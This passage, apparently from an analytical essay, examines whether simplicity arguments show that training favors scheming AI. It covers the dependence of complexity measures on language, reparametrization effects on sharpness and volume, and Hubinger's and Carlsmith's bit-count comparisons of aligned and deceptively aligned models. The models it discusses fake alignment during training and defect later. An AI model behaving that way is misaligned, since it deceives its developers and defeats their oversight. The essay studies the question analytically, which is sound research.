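In prediction, this worry has a good reply. Solomonoff prediction gives each program a prior probability that falls with its length, discards the programs that the data contradict, and predicts with the rest. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains that two such predictors with different languages almost surely come to agree as they see more data, so the choice of language affects only their early predictions.

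The reply doesn't apply to goals that training doesn't distinguish. If g and h earn the same reward on every training level, no level is evidence for one over the other. A ratio of 4,096 to 1 that came from the choice of language is therefore the same after training as before.

Neth also argues that the reply fails for any predictor that one could run. The argument uses a construction by Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence of digits by always choosing the digit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor gives the resulting infinite sequence probability zero. Two computable approximations to Solomonoff prediction may rule out different sequences in this way, and if they do, they may never agree.

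### The search for a natural machine

If one universal machine were the natural one, its ranking of goals could count as correct. Müller tried to identify the natural machines by how easily machines imitate each other. The rigged machine needs only one digit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs a long translator to imitate the rigged one. So perhaps unnatural machines are, in general, the ones that are hard to imitate.

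To make this exact, Müller feeds a universal machine random digits. After each digit, the machine's response to the remaining input defines the next machine. Müller follows only the digits that leave the machine universal, which gives a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would measure naturalness, and they wouldn't depend on where the walk began.

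No such shares exist. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines in which the walk mostly moves from each machine to the next. It has a chance of 1/2 of escaping to an ordinary machine at the first stage, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. The chance that it never escapes is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.289

A walk that enters the series has a more than one in four chance of never coming back. Some restricted families of machines do have fixed shares, but someone has to choose the family. Relabeling the outputs of every machine in a family also produces another family that could equally well be called natural.

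Müller thinks this relabeling will defeat every other attempt. Before we can assign a complexity to the state of a box of gas, we must write the state as a string, and we could list either the positions or the velocities first, in any number of formats. Goals must also be written as strings. Müller's theorems cover only one particular construction, so the conclusion about all other attempts is argued but not proved. A critic who objects that some ways of writing down a gas or a goal are obviously more contrived than others would need a measure of complexity to determine how contrived each one is, and that measure would also require a language.

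Leike and Hutter (2015) encounter the same circularity in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They observe that if we allow only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine, we still have to choose the reference machine.

Leike and Hutter also show how much can depend on the choice of universal machine. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler environments more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), they construct a universal machine that makes AIXI follow it. On that machine, one very simple environment gives no further reward after the first departure from the policy. AIXI keeps to the policy as long as the expected reward from doing so stays above a small threshold ε, so it never learns whether departing would really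 end its reward.

The translators can be short. With ε = 0.001, the rigged machine can imitate the original with 10 extra bits. For the original to imitate the rigged machine, the translator has to describe little more than the original machine, the policy and ε, so it is short if the policy is simple.

The same method can overturn a ranking of agents. Legg–Hutter intelligence scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI gets the top score if the agent and the score use the same machine. Leike and Hutter show that using a different machine for the score can push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to zero while the top score is close to one. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, they can also choose a machine that brings its score arbitrarily close to the top.

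### Green, grue and coins

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a version of this problem in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or if it is blue and has not been observed yet. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" predicts that the next one will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue. The first hypothesis seems simpler because the definition of "grue" needs an extra clause about observation. But suppose some people's basic words were "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if already observed and green otherwise. They would have to define "green" as "grue if already observed, and bleen otherwise", so the second hypothesis would seem simpler to them.

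Neth applies this to universal machines. A Python program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a machine Neth calls "gruesome", the second program is shorter. Which program is shorter depends on which operations the language treats as basic.

The two coin goals differ in the same way. In ordinary code, the short-term goal is longer because it includes a time limit. But suppose that in some language every instruction expires at the end of the episode unless it is marked otherwise. In that language, "collect coins" expresses the short-term goal, and the long-term goal is longer because it needs the mark. Such a language can be realistic, since training software commonly runs each episode as a loop that stops when the episode does, and code inside the loop needs no extra instructions for the time limit.

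### Simplicity realism

Many people will still feel that green really is simpler than grue. Carlsmith calls the general form of this view simplicity realism, which holds that simplicity is objective and independent of any language, and that different measures all track it imperfectly. He suspects that this view is implicit in some computer science discussions.

There is some evidence that different languages give similar rankings. Carlsmith's impression is that different measures often reach similar conclusions. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) reports experiments that counted how often different models of computation produced each short string. The frequencies from some of the models seemed to converge to a certain degree, and the choice of model mattered least for the most frequent strings. This is stronger evidence than agreement about long strings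 would be, because the additive constant matters most when strings are short.

Carlsmith doesn't want to assume simplicity realism, since the agreement could have many explanations. The languages may, for example, agree because people designed them for similar purposes and with similar habits of thought. The 2008 experiments only partly avoid this problem, because they too concern models that the experimenters had identified as natural.

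Realism about simplicity would also not be enough to decide a close case. A language may track objective simplicity and still fail to show which of two goals is simpler, if its error is larger than the difference between them. Nobody can measure that error to within a dozen bits. Carlsmith advises people who don't believe in objective simplicity to say which kind of simplicity they mean.

### Is a network architecture one more language?

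A network's architecture is the fixed arrangement of its layers and connections. It turns a list of weights into a function, much as a programming language turns a text into a computation, so some measures, such as prior mass, use the architecture in place of a language.

Whether this escapes the problem depends on how much an architecture resembles a language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* shows that a Transformer can be made to work as one. A compiler sets most of the network's weights to simulate a universal machine, and extra learned entries at the start of the input hold the program. The proof uses a prior that assigns probability 2^(−n) to a program of n bits and zero to every weight setting that doesn't encode a program. Under this prior, complexity in the network matches Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant, within the limits of the network's size. But this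 prior exists for the proof, and other priors on the same architecture give different code lengths. The paper calls the choice "potentially arbitrary".

In the post *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) asks about a more ordinary prior, one that spreads probability evenly over the weights, while deriving an error bound for networks that face new kinds of input. Bushnaq compares two idealized learners that both start with an even prior and update it on the data. One considers all programs of a fixed length on a universal machine with limited time and memory, and the other considers all weight settings of a network.

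A uniform prior over programs already favors simple computations. Suppose all programs are 100 bits long and some computation needs only 60 of those bits. The other 40 can take any values, so 2^40 of the 2^100 programs perform that computation, a share of 2^(−60). Weights that a network doesn't need could act like the 40 spare bits.

Bushnaq offers two conjectures about translating between these learners.

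- **From networks to programs:** for any setting of the network's weights, the learner that uses programs predicts about as well as that network, apart from the cost of specifying the weights and the cost of describing the architecture to the universal machine.
- **From programs to networks:** for any program, the learner that uses networks predicts about as well as that program, apart from the cost of specifying the program and the cost of describing the universal machine in the network's weights.

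The descriptions of the architecture and the machine serve as translators. If both conjectures held, replacing programs with networks would be hardly a bigger change than replacing one programming language with another.

Bushnaq expects that something like the conjecture from networks to programs is true, because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any precision. The conjecture from programs to networks is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since many of them cannot simulate a universal machine, even one with limited time and memory. For example, Bushnaq's definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials with adjustable coefficients, and an even prior over polynomials is unlikely to behave like an even prior over programs.

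Some architectures can run such simulations, including recurrent networks and Transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq first thought this ability would be enough, but the proof was harder than expected. A program's spare bits have no effect, whatever their values, but it is difficult to arrange a network so that its unused weights are equally harmless at every value. Bushnaq's attempts therefore kept producing a bound with an extra factor multiplying one of its terms.

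Such a factor could disrupt the ranking more than an additive constant could. Suppose the factor is at most two and the translators add nothing. A goal that takes 1,000 bits as a program could then take up to 2,000 bits in the network, while one that takes 1,500 bits as a program might still take only 1,500, so even a gap of 500 bits between programs would not determine which goal is simpler in the network.

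### Which measures need a language, and which need an architecture

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of language, and so does Hubinger's version of the simplicity argument, which compares lengths of code. Variants that also count running time have the same problem, and a translator can raise their scores by slowing programs down as well as by its own length. Under Levin's Kt, a translator that takes 100 bits and makes every program eight times slower can raise a score by 103 bits, 100 for its length and 3 for the slowdown. Estimating complexity with a compression program replaces the choice of language with the choice of compressor, and compressors also handle some patterns better than others. All these measures fail the first requirement for comparing goals, unless the gap between the goals is larger than the difference that translating between any of the languages under consideration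 can make.

Parameter count, weight norm, sharpness, prior mass, the learning coefficient and local volume all depend on the choice of architecture, though not on a choice of programming language. Prior mass and the usual form of local volume also depend on the distribution of the starting weights.

It is better for the ranking to depend on the architecture than on a language, because the architecture is a fact about the system under study. Someone who compares code lengths can pick Python or a gruesome language after training, whereas a developer picks the Transformer before training, which then has to work with the weights it provides. However, the ranking then applies to only one architecture. Coins forever could be a simpler goal than coins in this episode for a Transformer and a more complex one for a recurrent network. Both results could be correct, since the two architectures may differ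 in what they tend to learn.

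## Does the ranking change when the same network is written with different weights?

There are usually infinitely many ways to write down one network. Someone can change the weights to other values that compute the same function, or keep the network as it is and describe the whole weight space in new coordinates, for example by recording the logarithm of each weight. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes these two cases. The first, a symmetry, moves from one point of the weight space to another, whereas a change of coordinates relabels every point. A measure of simplicity can stay the same under one of these changes but not the other.

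### One function at two settings of the weights

A network with a single hidden unit can compute f(x) = b·relu(a·x), where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Since relu(10z) = 10·relu(z), multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves f(x) the same for every x. If the target is relu(x), and relu(x)² averages 1 over the data, the mean squared loss for positive a is (ab − 1)². The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore compute the same function with zero loss.

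The trace of the Hessian, the classical measure of sharpness, is 2(a² + b²). It rises from 4 at (1, 1) to 200.02 at (10, 0.1), and the squared norm rises from 2 to 100.01. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 at both points.

The difference in sharpness reflects a real difference in how well the two settings of the weights tolerate noise. Random noise with standard deviation 0.1 on each weight adds about 0.02 to the loss at (1, 1) and about 1 at (10, 0.1), which is as bad as always outputting zero. But this difference can reverse a ranking of functions. Suppose another network has 3·relu(x) as its target and computes it exactly, with a = b = √3. Its trace is 12 and its squared norm is 6, so by both measures it is more complex than relu(x) written as (1, 1) and simpler than relu(x) written as (10, 0.1).

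Transformers can also be rescaled without changing their predictions. Inside an attention head, the scores that relate one word to another depend on a query matrix and a key matrix only through their product, so doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every prediction the same. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists several such pairs. In the language model Pythia 410M, Kim found that the norms of the two matrices came to differ by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers during ordinary pretraining. In the two-weight example, making a six times as large as b would raise the trace from 4 to 12.3.

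### The case against sharpness

Many researchers have proposed that networks do well on new data because training finds flat minima, around which the loss rises slowly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses rescaling to argue against this explanation. For any minimum of a relu network with nonzero curvature, the paper constructs an equivalent minimum whose greatest curvature is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, the construction can make the loss steep in many directions at once. The rescaled network makes the same predictions, so it does equally well on new data, and flatness alone cannot explain that performance.

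Measuring the size of the low-loss region instead of its steepness has a different problem. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected region of low loss around every minimum has infinite volume, unless one of the layers is all zeros. In the two-weight network, for example, the loss is below ε in a strip around the curve ab = 1. The strip has an area of 2√ε·ln 10 between a = 1 and a = 10, the same area between 10 and 100, and so on, so its total area is infinite. If every minimum has an infinite score, the measure cannot rank any two of them.

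### Multiplying curvature by size

When the weights of one layer grow by a factor of c and another layer shrinks to compensate, the curvature with respect to the first layer falls by a factor of c². *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) therefore multiplies the curvature by the layer's squared norm, which grows by c² and cancels the change. For the weight a in the example, the product is a² · 2b², which is 1 × 2 = 2 at (1, 1) and 100 × 0.02 = 2 at (10, 0.1). For the rival function 3·relu(x), it is 18 however the 3 is split between the weights, so the two functions now keep their order.

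The 2019 measure can still change when individual neurons are rescaled by different factors. Relative flatness, the later measure from Petzka and colleagues, also stays the same under most of these rescalings. It can change when the rescaled neurons feed the layer being studied, but standardizing their outputs beforehand prevents this.

These repairs also help in practice. Petzka and colleagues trained a small image classifier to 110 different minima and compared several measures with the gap between its error on new data and on training data. Relative flatness correlated most strongly with that gap, ahead of the Hessian trace and the weight norm. The Fisher–Rao norm, the only other measure unaffected by rescaling, had the weakest correlation, so meeting this requirement does not ensure that a measure predicts the gap well.

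### Changing the coordinates

For positive weights, let s = log a and t = log b. The loss becomes (e^(s+t) − 1)², and the trace of its Hessian with respect to s and t is 4 at every minimum, so (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equally sharp in these coordinates. Dinh and colleagues show that, given a finite number of minima, one can choose coordinates that make some of them flatter or sharper relative to the rest. Choosing coordinates this way is much like designing a programming language in which a favored goal has a one-bit program.

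Kristiadi and colleagues reply that the disagreement comes from leaving out the metric, the rule for measuring small distances. Sharpness needs a metric because it compares a rise in loss with a distance moved. The usual formula uses ordinary Euclidean distance in a and b. Because the matrix for this metric is the identity, people leave it out and then fail to convert it when they change coordinates. The conversion takes three steps.

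1. A small step has squared length da² + db². Since da = a·ds and db = b·dt, this equals a²ds² + b²dt². In the new coordinates the metric G is therefore a diagonal matrix with entries a² and b².
2. The Hessian H in the new coordinates has 2 in every entry at a minimum.
3. Instead of the trace of H, take the trace of G⁻¹H, which is 2/a² + 2/b².

The result is 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1), the same as in the original coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, at a minimum, the determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H don't change with the coordinates either. Transforming G along with the coordinates also preserves the peaks of a probability density and the path of gradient descent as the step size approaches zero.

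Ignoring how a network's weights are written can distort the ranking. One trained network had an average score of −212.7 on a standard Bayesian measure in ordinary coordinates, but −227.1 after weight normalization, a common technique that stores the length and direction of the weights separately. Its fit to the data was identical in both cases. The difference of 14.4 nats, or about 21 bits, could reverse a 12-bit gap between two goals.

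With this repair, each point gets the same score in every coordinate system. But (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) still get different scores, and Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) presents a measure that stays the same when layers are rescaled but changes under nonlinear changes of coordinates. The repair works for any metric, so someone still has to choose one. If we had measured length in s and t from the start, both points would have scored 4 in every coordinate system.

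One candidate is the Fisher metric, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's predictions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) offers a proof that sharpness measured this way is the same for all weights that compute the same function. But a large network has many directions in which the predictions don't change. Steps in those directions have length zero, so the metric G has no inverse. Even the two-weight network has one such direction, along the curve ab = 1. Kristiadi and colleagues note that practitioners usually get around this with damping. Damping adds a small constant to the metric in every direction, and this constant depends on the original coordinates.

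### Counts, volumes and the learning coefficient

Rescaling changes neither the total number of weights nor the number in use. Rotation can change the number in use, which Carlsmith's parameter simplicity relies on. Suppose a network multiplies its input by the vector v = (1, 0) and then takes the dot product of the result with u = (1, 0). Two of its four weights are nonzero. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees makes each about (0.71, 0.71), so all four weights are now in use. The function is the same because u·v is still 1. The squared norm also stays at 2, so the norm is the more reliable measure here.

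Prior mass accounts for symmetries by definition, because the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both count toward the same function's total. It also stays the same under a change of coordinates if we convert the prior along with the weights. Using the same formula in the new coordinates gives a different prior. For example, if a and b each follow a standard bell curve, the network computes relu(x), with ab within 0.1 of 1, with probability 1.3%, or 6.2 bits. If log a and log b follow that bell curve instead, the probability is 5.7%, or 4.1 bits.

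The learning coefficient is the most robust of the candidates. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables near the minimum. Such a change scales small volumes by a factor that stays within fixed limits, so it can alter the constant c in V(ε) ≈ cε^λ but not the exponent λ, which is the learning coefficient.

The estimate of λ is less robust to rescaling, because the sampler keeps its samples near the trained weights by penalizing ordinary distance. In the example, if nβ, which multiplies the loss, and γ, the strength of the penalty, are both 100, a quadratic approximation to the loss gives an estimate of about 0.40 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1). A weaker penalty brings both estimates close to the true value of 0.5. Lau and colleagues report an experiment that confirms the invariance under rescaling.

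Local volume, which measures the neighborhood of a single trained network, can change when the same network is written with different weights. Suppose a neuron has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing one by 10 stretches the neighborhood tenfold in two directions and squeezes it tenfold in one, so its volume grows by a factor of 10. In general, multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing weights by α multiplies the volume by α^(n₁−n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incoming and outgoing weights. For a neuron with 1,000 incoming and 500 outgoing weights, a rescaling of only 10% changes the complexity by 69 bits, whereas Carlsmith estimated that the simplest schemer could save at most 50 bits.

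The hidden neurons of a Transformer often have equal numbers of incoming and outgoing weights, in which case rescaling them doesn't change the ordinary volume. But Scherlis and Belrose usually weight the volume by the distribution of the initial weights, so its location also matters. Under a standard bell curve, the probability density at (10, 0.1) is lower than at (1, 1) by a factor of about 2^71.

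### Training depends on coordinates too

So far we have treated it as a flaw when a measure changes with the weights while the function stays the same. One objection is that training can also change when the same function is written with different weights. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) says that its measure, the scalar curvature, is not invariant under a change of parameters "and it should not be". If training depends on how a network is written, a measure that ignores this may discard part of what determines the result.

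In a small example from Kim, the effect of a training step depends on which weights produce the output. The output is ab and the loss is (ab)²/2, so training should drive ab to zero. One network starts at (a, b) = (1, 1) and another at (10, 0.1), so both output 1. After one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, the first outputs 0.98 and the second outputs exactly 0. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, adjusts each weight's step to the size of its past gradients. With the same learning rate, its first step moves every weight by 0.01, so the outputs become 0.98 and 0.90.

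Kim proves that no standard optimizer keeps the two networks equivalent if both use the same learning rate. To stay equivalent, the enlarged weight would have to move further than the original, but its gradient is smaller. Standard optimizers take a smaller or equal step when the gradient is smaller.

Rescaling a language model's weights can greatly affect its later training. Kim trained a Transformer with 124 million weights for 10,000 steps, reset the optimizer, rescaled the matrix pairs in one copy and trained both copies for 5,000 more steps. The rescaling changed the loss by less than 0.0001 at the restart. By the end, the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 24.6 for the rescaled copy and 20.8 for the other. However, Kim deliberately made the imbalance severe. In a separate comparison without imposed rescaling, regularly rebalancing the pairs made almost no difference to the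 final perplexity.

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that rotating the whole weight space also rotates the path of stochastic gradient descent, but not the path of Adam. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studies rotations that don't change the network's function, such as rotating the query and key matrices of an attention head together. Singh trained pairs of small Transformers that initially differed only by such a rotation. Pairs trained with gradient descent kept computing the same function, up to rounding error, but pairs trained with Adam diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56%.

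Adam's dependence on coordinates can affect how simple its solutions are. In another experiment, Singh used different optimizers to reconstruct a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 (one built from three simple patterns) from too few measurements to determine it. All of them fitted the measurements. Adam's solutions had an effective rank of 14.5. A version of Adam with one step size shared by all the weights, which is unaffected by rotating the coordinates, produced solutions with an effective rank of 5.4 that were much closer to the true matrix. Singh attributes about 30% of the difference in accuracy to the broken rotational symmetry and the rest to Adam's uneven step sizes. So a choice of coordinates that has no effect on the loss can change which of several equally well-fitting solutions training finds, and how simple that solution is.

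Weight decay, the penalty on the squared norm of the weights, depends more obviously on how the same network is written. The penalty is about 50 times as large for the weights (10, 0.1) as for (1, 1).

### Which invariances survive the objection?

The objection establishes that (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different starting points for further training, but they are still the same agent. The probability that training produces that agent is the sum of the probabilities of all the weight settings that compute its function, some of which may be far easier to reach than others. Coordinates can affect each of these probabilities, but the total is a property of the function. Any score that claims to rank agents must therefore still give an agent the same value whichever of its weight settings is examined.

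Prior mass meets this condition because it adds up the prior probability of all the weight settings that compute the same function. Another measure that meets it is the smallest squared norm among those settings. For the two-weight network, the smallest squared norm that gives a product ab is 2|ab|, which is 2 for relu(x) and 6 for 3·relu(x). This measure may be more relevant if weight decay has had time to balance the weights.

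If a change of coordinates converts the prior, the metric and the optimizer's update rule along with the weights, the training run is the same in new notation, and the ranking must stay the same. But a developer who stores the logarithms of the weights and applies the usual Adam update to them has built a different training procedure. It may favor different goals, so a change in the measure's ranking could be correct.

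Researchers who score one particular trained network, as with sharpness or local volume, can safely ignore a rewriting of its weights only if that rewriting would not have affected its training. Kim and Singh's results show which rewritings meet this condition.

| Rewriting that preserves the function | Gradient descent | Adam | Weight-decay penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering hidden units | Networks stay equivalent | Networks stay equivalent | Unchanged |
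| Rotating both matrices of a pair | Networks stay equivalent | Networks diverge | Unchanged |
| Enlarging one matrix and shrinking its partner | Networks diverge | Networks diverge | Changes |

Relative flatness stays the same under a kind of rescaling that affects every optimizer in the table. Local volume under the initialization distribution changes with that rescaling, but it can give one agent many different scores. Kim's rebalancing method suggests a compromise. It rescales each pair of matrices until their norms are equal, so weight settings that differ only by such a rescaling end up at the same point. Researchers could balance two trained networks this way before comparing their local volumes. The method rescales each matrix as a whole, so differences in the scale of individual neurons would remain.

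## Can a goal's complexity be counted separately from the rest of the network?

Training produces whole networks, but the simplicity argument for scheming compares only their goals. In his talk, Hubinger treats a network's complexity as a sum with a separate term for the goal. The argument then depends on whether the goal's complexity can be counted separately from that of the rest of the network.

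### Hubinger's sum

Hubinger imagines a model with three parts. The world model is its knowledge of how the world works, the optimization procedure is the machinery that finds ways to reach a goal, and the goal is whatever that machinery aims at:

C(model) = C(world model) + C(optimization procedure) + C(goal)

A model that does well on hard and varied tasks must have a good world model and a competent optimization procedure, whatever its goal. Hubinger therefore assumes that these two parts have essentially the same complexity in every class of model, so they cancel out of the comparison. He then looks for the simplest goal in each of three classes.

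- An internally aligned model has the whole training objective written into its goal, so it pays for the objective's full complexity.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer instead, meaning an instruction that picks out the objective within the world model. It pays for the simplest pointer that always leads to the right objective.
- A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, pays only for the simplest long-term goal there is, perhaps something to do with paperclips or stamps.

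Making the training objective more complicated makes both kinds of aligned model more complex, but not the schemer. Hubinger concludes that the schemer is the simplest of the three when the objective is complicated enough.

Hubinger doesn't expect real models to look exactly like this, but he thinks the conclusions will carry over. One questioner objected that a schemer should need a larger model, because it has to reason about training as well as its own goal. Hubinger answered that simplicity concerns only how hard a model is to specify, and he counted the extra reasoning as a loss of speed. That accounts for the time the reasoning takes, but Carlsmith raises the possibility that the instructions for it also take up bits. Working out when to defect, for example, could require extra weights, especially if a model's pursuit of goals is "messy" and doesn't divide cleanly into parts.

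### Why complexities don't simply add

Even for plain strings of symbols, the complexity of a pair is usually less than the sum of the two strings' separate complexities. For example, suppose two editions of a dictionary differ in ten entries. A program that prints both can contain the first edition and a list of ten changes, but adding the editions' separate complexities would count nearly the whole dictionary twice.

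The correct formula is the chain rule. If K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both x and y, then

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) + O(1)

where x* is the shortest program for x, and O(1) is an error that stays below some fixed limit however long x and y are. Bailie (2016), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and the Symmetry of Algorithmic Information*, gives an equivalent version in which the condition is x together with the number K(x). If the condition is x alone, the error can grow with the logarithm of the pair's complexity. The lecture notes *Lecture 3. Symmetry of Information* credit Kolmogorov and Levin with the logarithmic result.

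One half of the rule is easy to prove, since a program for x followed by a program that turns x into y will produce both. The other half is that no program for the pair can be much shorter than the shortest programs for those two steps combined, which can be proved by a counting argument.

1. Let the pair (x, y) have complexity n. Fewer than 2^(n+1) pairs have complexity n or less, and a computer that knows n can list them one by one.
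2. Suppose about 2^m of the listed pairs begin with x. Anyone who has x can then specify y by its place among them, which takes about m bits, so K(y | x) is at most about m.
3. No more than about 2^(n−m) strings can each begin that many pairs. The place of x among those strings takes about n − m bits, so K(x) is at most about n − m.
4. Adding the two limits gives K(x) + K(y | x) of at most about n, the complexity of the pair. Specifying n and m takes some extra bits, and these are the source of the logarithmic error.

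For a network with world model W, optimization procedure O and goal G, the rule gives

K(W, O, G) = K(W) + K(O | W*) + K(G | (W, O)*) + O(1)

The goal's term in the total is therefore the number of bits it adds once the rest of the network is specified. Counting this way can reverse which of two goals is simpler. Suppose goal A is to act honestly, which takes 60 bits to define from scratch but only 9 bits to pick out in a world model where honesty is a central concept. Goal B is to produce a short mathematical pattern, which takes 20 bits from scratch and 11 bits in the same world model, which seldom uses that pattern. If the world model takes 1,000 bits and we ignore the optimization procedure, the total is 1,009 bits with goal A and 1,011 with goal B.

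| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal described alone | 60 bits | 20 bits |
| Goal described given the world model | 9 bits | 11 bits |
| Total by plain addition | 1,060 bits | 1,020 bits |
| Total by the chain rule | 1,009 bits | 1,011 bits |

If each extra bit halves a network's prior probability, plain addition makes B about a trillion times as probable as A, while the chain rule makes A four times as probable as B.

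The chain rule corrects the double counting, but it is too imprecise to establish a two-bit lead, because its fixed error depends on the description language and may well exceed two bits. The logarithmic version can have an even larger error. For a world model of a trillion bits, the base-2 logarithm is about 40, so an error of that order would be nearly as large as the 50 bits that Carlsmith allows for the schemer's whole advantage.

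We can't always avoid conditional complexity by finding the information that the goal and the world model share and assigning it to the world model. Muchnik (1998), in *On common information*, gives a new proof of Gács and Körner's result that some pairs of strings have common information that nobody can "materialize" as a string of its own. For example, in a suitable finite geometry, a random line and a random point on it each take about 2n bits to describe, but together they take only 3n. They share n bits, yet there is no n-bit string that one could work out from the line alone and also from the point alone. A goal could overlap with a world model in the same way, without any identifiable part of the network being the overlap.

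### What does a pointer cost?

Hubinger explains pointers with a duckling. It could hatch with a detailed picture of its mother built in, but the rule "care about the first thing you see" is simpler because the duckling learns what its mother looks like from experience. The rule fails if the first thing the duckling sees is a human. A model that wants what its developers want faces the same difficulty, since it could point to whatever a certain person says, whatever the head of the company says, or whatever is in a certain computer's memory. Hubinger argues that thorough training would eventually distinguish these pointers, so one precise enough to survive training may take many bits.

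In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give the relevant measure as "description complexity given a good world model", which corresponds to the conditional term in the chain rule. They argue that, by this measure, the goal of predicting the next word takes almost no bits to describe, because nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in modeling the world. The goal of satisfying human preferences could still take many bits, because the model has to specify where those preferences are in its world model.

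Hubinger and colleagues also describe a complication for the prediction goal. A predictor needs a rule for how facts about the world turn into the data it predicts, which they call its "camera". Many such rules agree on the training data and differ elsewhere, for instance in a future where no human collects the data. But a schemer needs a camera too. If it wants paperclips, it must be able to tell how many there are in any possible state of the world, so even "paperclips" may be a more complex goal than one would expect from a single word. They expect the relative complexity of these cameras to be the main factor in how likely scheming is for predictive models.

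Carlsmith asks why pointing at a complicated concept should be more complex than pointing at a simple one. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may take more weights to represent, but once a model has both concepts, the instruction in each case is just "go for that".

Pointing to a simple concept would take fewer bits than pointing to a complex one if the model kept its concepts in a numbered database with the simplest first. Carlsmith imagines pleasure at location 15 and wabi-sabi at location 125,355. Written in binary, these locations take 4 and 17 digits, so the pointers differ by 13 bits even if the concepts take 23 and 10,000 weights to store. This difference depends on a particular way of storing concepts, and someone would have to explain why concepts that take fewer weights to store also take fewer bits to look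 up.

Carlsmith thinks the simplicity argument is stronger if it ignores the information needed to store concepts and counts only the information needed to point to one as a goal. Suppose the specified goal is at location 12,634, reward is at 35,364, and some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first hundred. The locations then take 14, 16 and at most 7 binary digits, so pointing to the schemer's goal takes at least 7 fewer bits than pointing to the specified goal and at least 9 fewer than pointing to reward. The schemer has this advantage because more goals would motivate scheming, which gives more locations to choose from. But a network has no numbered list of concepts, and Carlsmith advises against relying on the picture. In a real network, the relevant measure is how many weights training must change before an existing concept starts to guide behavior, and intuitions about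 which concepts are complicated give little help in estimating that number.

### Two estimates of the schemer's saving

Carlsmith gives separate estimates for storing a concept and for pointing at it. For storage, he assumes that a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. That is at most a million weights per concept. If the simplest schemer's goal took a single weight, leaving honesty out would save at most 999,999 weights, or about a millionth of the model.

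The division gives an average, and honesty could take more weights than the average concept. Concepts also probably share weights, so it isn't clear that the weights for each can be counted separately. But Carlsmith considers the estimate conservative, and a schemer can't really save weights by leaving out the concept of honesty, because it has to know what honesty is to pretend to be honest.

The other estimate is that labeling one of 2^50 concepts takes 50 bits. Fifty bits limits only the average length of a label, because a code that gives some concepts very short labels must give others long ones. If the simplest non-schemer's goal had an unusually long label, the schemer could save more than 50 weights.

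If each bit halves the prior probability, being 50 bits simpler would make the schemer's goal about a million billion times as probable, even though 50 weights are a negligible share of a trillion. Hubinger reasons in bits in this way, describing developers as some number of bits "underwater" according to how strongly training favors schemers by default. A deficit of 10 bits might need only a modest remedy, such as combining several models, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. When a commenter asked about doubling or quadrupling the pressure against deception, Hubinger replied that this amounts to only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap were so small in either direction.

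Two people could agree that the schemer saves 50 bits and disagree about whether it matters. If simplicity helps only because it frees weights for other uses, as in the account Carlsmith finds most compelling, freeing 50 weights hardly helps. If training acts like a prior over programs, 50 bits could decide the outcome.

### Kirk's objection to the sum

In his comment on Hubinger's talk, Robert Kirk also argues that the sum is inconsistent about where the training objective is described. A schemer can do well in training only if it knows what training rewards, so its world model must contain a full specification of the objective, in a form that lets the optimization procedure plan to satisfy it. Kirk concludes that either the schemer's world model is more complex than the aligned model's, or both contain the specification and the aligned model can simply point to it.

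Suppose the training objective takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch and 12 bits to point at, and the schemer's own goal takes 8 bits.

| Where the objective is described | Aligned model | Schemer |
|---|---|---|
| In the aligned model's goal, with no charge to the schemer | 1,000 bits | 8 bits |
| In both world models, at equal cost | 12 bits | 8 bits |
| In the aligned model's goal and the schemer's world model | 1,000 bits | 1,008 bits |

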